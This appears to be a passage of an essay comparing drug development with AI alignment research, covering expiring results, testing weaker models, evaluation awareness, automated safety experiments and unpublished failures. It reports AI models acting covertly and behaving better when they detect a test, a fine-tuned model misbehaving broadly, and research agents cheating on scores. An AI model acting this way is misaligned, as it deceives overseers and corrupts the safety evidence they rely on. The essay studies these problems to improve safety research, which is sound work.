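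The statement should specify the disease, the patients and the timing, because changing any of them can change the answer. Olaparib helped patients with BRCA mutations and apparently did not help other patients with triple-negative breast cancer. Timing is the easiest to forget, since two trials can enrol people with the same diagnosis and gene variants at stages of the disease that are decades apart.

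Lp(a)HORIZON does not contradict the claim that lowering Lp(a) will prevent first heart attacks, but people who make that claim can no longer rely on the confidence that existed before the trial. Much of that confidence came from assuming that a lifelong genetic difference predicts what a drug will do in adults, and that assumption was wrong in its first large test for Lp(a).

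## Where alignment research differs from drug development

The pelacarsen result should still hold in twenty years, because human arteries will work much as they do now. AI developers replace their models every year or so, and a result from one model may not apply to the next. Models also differ from patients in that they can detect that someone is testing them and are very cheap to experiment on. Some of these differences weaken the comparison with drugs, although versions of several also occur in medicine.

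### Results that expire

A result about an alignment technique can stop holding as models improve. A technique that failed because the models were too weak may work later, as debate seems to have done once the debaters were better than GPT-4. A technique that works now may also stop working. Dung and Mai expect RLHF to fail in systems far beyond human ability, because raters would have to reward true statements without being able to tell which ones are true.

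A result can stop holding even for the same model once that model is trained further. Dung and Mai describe an experiment in which Betley and colleagues took language models that had already had standard alignment training and fine-tuned them to write insecure code. The models then behaved badly on many unrelated subjects.

An antibiotic that once cured an infection may fail today because the bacteria that survived it passed on their resistance. Many lung tumours likewise became resistant to the early EGFR drugs. AZD9291 later worked against the same receptor, so the target hypothesis was still valid even though the early drugs' good results no longer held.

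Doctors deal with antibiotic resistance by testing again. A laboratory can expose a patient's bacteria to several antibiotics before the doctor chooses one. AI developers could likewise rerun old experiments on each new model, although the tests also become outdated. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) notes that benchmarks need new questions as models become more capable and the old ones become easy.

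The comparison with drug resistance is only partly reassuring. Resistance usually appears in some patients before others, which gives doctors some warning, whereas a developer can release a new model to millions of people on the same day. Dung and Mai list sudden jumps in ability among the conditions that could defeat several techniques at once. For example, if developers rely on each generation of models to supervise the next, a large jump could leave the older model too weak to supervise the new one.

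Results about alignment techniques should therefore state the conditions under which they hold. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, recommend that drug researchers borrow the term "domains of validity" from physics. Classical mechanics correctly predicts the path of a jumping flea and the orbits of Neptune's moons, but not how electrons move around atoms, so physicists use it only where it works. For a drug trial, the domain covers the disease, the patients and the timing. For an alignment technique, it should cover the model's type, capability, further training and use.

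### Mice and weaker models

AI safety researchers want to know how to control systems more capable than people, but they can experiment only on the systems that exist. Some call this the lab-mice problem, because it is like having to learn human medicine from mice alone. Researchers have now seen models act covertly in tests, so part of the original worry, that existing systems were too weak to deceive their supervisors and so left little to study, is out of date. The remaining gap is between systems whose work people can check and systems whose work they can't. Dung and Mai compare people dealing with the second kind to gorillas trying to judge a debate between humans.

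Few therapies tested in animals are later approved for use in people. Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues (2024) used 122 earlier reviews to follow 281 therapies first tested in animals more than ten years before. Half of them reached a human study of some kind, 40 per cent reached a randomised trial and 5 per cent won approval. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* examined 83 drug therapies for acute injuries that had gone from tests in small rodents to clinical trials. Only three were new drugs that regulators approved for the use tested.

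These figures don't measure how often animal tests mislead, because a therapy can also miss approval when money runs out, manufacturing proves difficult or the trial is badly designed, as Sueur (2026) points out in *The 5% Problem*. Sueur, who favours replacing animal tests, relies more on the finding that drug effects shrink when researchers make animal experiments more rigorous. He takes this as a sign that better experiments won't fix the problem. But a smaller effect in mice may be a more accurate forecast of a small effect in people.

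Ineichen and colleagues also report 86 per cent "concordance" between positive results in animals and people. This figure compares how often studies were positive in each group, not whether the same therapy worked in both. If 80 per cent of therapies worked in animals and 80 per cent worked in people, concordance by this measure would be perfect. But if the two sets of results were unrelated, they would disagree for 32 per cent of therapies. Direct comparisons are rarer. *Animal to human translation*, a review of such work, cites one that covered six treatments and found agreement for three.

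Animal and human results often disagree for specific reasons. Ineichen and colleagues note that researchers frequently tested stroke treatments on young, healthy animals, while the patients were old and had several illnesses. After a cardiac arrest, animals typically got the drug after about 9.5 minutes and people after about 19.4 minutes. Hartung (2024) explains in *The (misleading) role of animal models in drug development* that thalidomide causes birth defects in primates and certain breeds of rabbit but not in the standard laboratory strains of rat and rabbit.

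AI researchers can look for mismatches like these before they rely on a test. For example, the test model may be too weak to plan ahead, or the test conversations may be much shorter than real ones. Researchers can also try a technique on models of several sizes. Chen and colleagues developed training methods on small open models, and the methods they selected still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. That result is useful but covers a narrow range, like showing that a drug works in rats as well as mice.

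A technique that works on a weak model may not work on a strong one, just as a drug that works in mice may not work in humans. Failures are more likely to carry over. If a technique can't stop a weak model from misbehaving, it probably won't stop a strong one either. The exception is a technique like debate, which needs capable models to work at all.

Drug developers eventually stop relying on mice and test the drug in people. For the worst harms from AI, researchers can't take that last step. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, observes that nobody can ethically test a system to failure when the failure might be a catastrophe. Long runs of safe behaviour are a poor substitute. After *n* independent tests without a serious failure, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the failure rate is roughly

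3 / *n*.

A model that passes 3,000 tests without a failure could still have a failure rate of one in 1,000, and it would take three million such tests to bring that upper limit down to one in a million. Even then, the limit would apply only if the tests resembled real use and the model behaved the same way in both.

### When a model recognises the test

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, reported on training meant to stop models from scheming, or secretly pursuing aims of their own. It taught models to reason, before acting, about written principles against scheming. The researchers then counted covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions in 13 per cent of cases before the training and in 0.4 per cent afterwards.

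The fall is large, but the researchers could not rule out that some of it came from the model recognising that it was in a test. They found causal evidence that models take fewer covert actions when they believe someone is evaluating them and more when they don't.

A hypothetical example shows how misleading this could be. Suppose a model acts covertly in 15 per cent of cases when it doesn't suspect a test and in 2 per cent when it does. It recognises 20 per cent of the tests, so researchers measure a covert-action rate of 12.4 per cent. Training then makes the model recognise 95 per cent of the tests and changes nothing else. The measured rate falls to about 2.7 per cent, but the rate in real use, where the model doesn't suspect a test, is still 15 per cent. In drug terms, the training would have had an off-target effect that improved the surrogate endpoint.

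Patients behave differently when they know they are in a trial, and doctors handle this by blinding, which hides who gets the drug and who gets the placebo. Blinding isn't enough for AI, because a model that recognises a test can behave well whether or not it received the alignment training being tested. Researchers have to keep the model from recognising that it is being tested, and this gets harder as models improve.

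Unlike doctors, AI researchers can change a model's internal activity to make it less likely to suspect a test, then run the same case again. If the model still behaves well, test awareness becomes a much weaker explanation for its good behaviour. Checking whether the model mentions a test in its written reasoning is easier but less reliable, because a model might recognise a test without writing it down.

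In their experiments with larger models, Chen and colleagues took the simpler precaution of rejecting any method that made a model more aware of being evaluated. This guards against the problem in the invented example, but it doesn't remove whatever awareness the model had at the start.

Again, failures are easier to trust than successes. If a model misbehaves even after identifying a situation as a possible test, that is strong evidence that the technique has not worked.

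### Cheap experiments and better tests

A phase 3 drug trial can take years, whereas each attempt in Chen and colleagues' alignment study, published in August 2026, used about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The study covered 1,601 methods for addressing ten known failures, including deception, obeying jailbreaks and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). For each failure, five AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model. The agents could see one another's results and continued for up to 48 hours or until they stopped improving.

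A separate program scored each trained model on three to five safety benchmarks. For each benchmark, it calculated

share of the gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score),

then took the geometric mean. A method that failed to improve even one of the benchmarks therefore scored zero. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

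For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The selected methods also did better in almost all of the longer simulated conversations that the team used as a final check. Twenty-eight experienced researchers had supplied ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' winner was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck probably inflated its score.

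Chen and colleagues report other limits of the study. The benchmarks only approximate how models behave in use, and the team did not test whether the improvements persist after extensive further training on other tasks. The agents can't work on a failure that has no benchmark. They cheated in 39 of the 1,601 cases the team examined, most often by resubmitting an unchanged method because random variation might give it a higher score.

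The drug industry's experience is a reason not to expect too much from faster research. Scannell and Bosley report that DNA sequencing has become more than a billion times faster since the 1970s, and that a new way of combining chemicals let each chemist make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules a year. Yet the inflation-adjusted cost of developing a new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010.

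Their explanation centres on predictive validity, the correlation between how candidates rank on a test and how they would rank on the outcome that matters. In their mathematical model, where good candidates are rare, raising this correlation by 0.1 often improved the choice of candidates more than testing ten times as many. One test with a correlation of 0.9 also did better than three successive tests with correlations of 0.6. It required screening 14 candidates for each true success, compared with 70 for the three tests.

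A simpler calculation shows why. If test scores and true quality both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of *ρ*, the candidate with the top score has an expected true quality of

*ρ* × (expected top score),

with both measured in standard deviations above the average. The top score among 150 candidates is expected to be about 2.65, and among 1,500 about 3.36. Ten times as many candidates therefore improve the winner by 27 per cent. Raising *ρ* from 0.3 to 0.4 improves it by 33 per cent. If *ρ* is zero, the winner is no better than average however many candidates the researchers test. More candidates become the better investment once the test is already good, since raising *ρ* from 0.6 to 0.7 adds only 17 per cent.

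Nobody knows *ρ* for alignment benchmarks, because nobody can yet compare today's scores with the safety of much more capable systems. Chen and colleagues found that models did better in the simulated conversations as their benchmark scores rose, which is encouraging. But both measures are stand-ins for the safety of those more capable systems, and Scannell and Bosley warn that a test isn't valid just because it agrees with other tests.

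They also suggest that the diseases still lacking effective drugs tend to be those with poor laboratory tests, because a highly predictive test leads to an effective drug and researchers then move on. This is a hypothesis, but alignment could easily follow the same pattern. Failures with good benchmarks would be fixed first, leaving those that are rare, slow to appear or deliberately hidden. A high success rate on the failures with good benchmarks would then be very weak evidence about the rest.

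Cheap experiments are still valuable for interpreting failures. Researchers can train several copies of a model, vary one thing at a time and run controls that would require a drug company to pay for another trial. They could also check whether each new safety test correctly ranks techniques with known effects. Scannell and Bosley recommend the same for drugs, using standard collections of known compounds. Checking the tests this way might well do more good than testing another thousand techniques.

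### Failures that nobody records

Researchers normally enter a clinical trial in a public registry, such as ClinicalTrials.gov, before it starts, so a failed trial stays on record even if nobody publishes the result. *Scientific productivity* examined a set of registered trials from phase 2 onwards and found that about half had negative results, compared with only about 10 per cent of published scientific papers. The two groups are not strictly comparable, but it is hard to believe that laboratory experiments succeed nine times in ten.

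Laboratory work on drugs has had no comparable registry, and researchers have often been unable to reproduce its published findings. *Managing risks in drug discovery* reports that industry researchers could reproduce the main findings of only six of 53 landmark cancer studies. In another analysis, more than two thirds of 57 drug discovery projects had major discrepancies with the published data. The review adds that "reproducibility" has no agreed definition, so these figures are rough.

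Alignment research is closer to laboratory research than to clinical research in this respect. Navaie checked ten alignment papers for signs of good practice. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Only one met his standard for complete reporting, though nine discussed their limitations substantively. Navaie coded the papers alone for this pilot study, and he was proposing stricter rules at the time. Finding no independent checks in ten papers is also compatible with a true rate of up to 28 per cent. He is preparing a larger study with a second coder.

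Unrecorded failures make the published results misleading. Suppose 20 teams try a worthless technique, and each has a 5 per cent chance of a positive result by luck. The chance that at least one team gets a positive result is 64 per cent. If one team does, and only that team publishes, readers see one success and no failures. A later failure will then look like an exception, even though failure is the usual result.

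Navaie wants alignment researchers to register their hypotheses in advance and report null results, citing trial registries as a precedent. An alignment registry would need to withhold some details, because publishing how a safeguard failed could help someone bypass it, whereas publishing a drug's failure rarely creates that danger. Navaie proposes several levels of disclosure, in which researchers list what they are withholding and explain why. At a minimum, a registry could record that a test took place and whether the technique passed.

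Automation could make it easy to record and share results, including failures. In Chen and colleagues' system, each agent must describe its method in a short paper before it sees any results. The agent can't change the paper afterwards, and it posts its result to a forum that the other agents read. When the team removed the forum in an experiment on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 23.3 to 17.1 per cent. The team ran each version only once, so the drop could be due to chance, but it would also make sense if the forum had been helping agents avoid one another's mistakes.

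### Many results, one piece of evidence

Dung and Mai ask what happens when developers use several safety techniques together and rely on at least one of them to work. If ten techniques each have a 10 per cent chance of failing, and their failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If they all fail under the same conditions, it is still 10 per cent. Even a 1 per cent chance of a condition that defeats every technique keeps the overall risk at 1 per cent or higher, however many techniques the developers add.

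Dung and Mai assessed seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them, including early deception by a model and collusion between AI systems. RLHF, its variant that uses AI feedback, and a method in which weaker systems supervise stronger ones shared almost all their weak points, because all three are added to models trained in the same standard way. Debate and representation engineering had largely different weak points, and if developers could combine them, the two would cover almost all of the seven conditions. The analysis is theoretical, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory.

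Techniques that share weaknesses can provide overlapping evidence as well as overlapping protection. If RLHF and its AI-feedback variant both fail against a deceptive model, the second failure adds little evidence, as with AstraZeneca's near-identical back-up molecules. Successes can overlap too. If five techniques all pass a test that the model detects as a test, the five results may show only that the model detected the test.

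A search through hundreds of methods can establish less when most of them are similar. When Chen and colleagues' agents worked on sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95 per cent used a family of techniques that train a model to prefer some answers over others. If all of these had failed, that would have been strong evidence against those two approaches but weak evidence that no training method could work.

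### Which drug practices carry over

| Drug practice | Use in alignment research |
|---|---|
| **Carries over** | |
| Measure engagement separately from benefit | The retraining test for unlearning already does this |
| Include a positive control | Easier than in medicine, because researchers can plant a flaw they know how to remove |
| Say in advance what result would count against the target | Needs no change |
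| Try unrelated compounds before rejecting a target | Try techniques with different weak points |
| **Needs adapting** | |
| Blinding | Hide the test, not only who had the treatment |
| Trial registration | Withhold details that would help an attacker |
| State the disease, patients and timing | State the model, its abilities and its later training, and test again on new models |
| Genetic evidence | Compare models that differed in one property from the start of training |
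| **Does not apply** | |
| Historical success rates as a starting point | Too few recorded attempts, on models that keep changing |
| A final trial that counts the worst outcome | Nobody can allow the outcome to happen |

AI models don't inherit genes, but researchers can adapt the logic of genetic evidence. They can compare a model trained on filtered data, which never learned dangerous biology, with one that did learn it, much as they compare people born with high and low Lp(a). The pelacarsen trial is a reason for caution here too. The comparison can show that a model is safer without the knowledge, but not that removing the knowledge after training would make it equally safe.

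Without historical success rates as a shared starting point, two reasonable people can start from very different probabilities and still disagree after seeing the same failure. If one starts at 0.70 and the other at 0.20, a failure like the one in the earlier worked example, with engagement certain, lowers their probabilities to about 0.33 and 0.05, so the first would probably try again and the second would probably stop.
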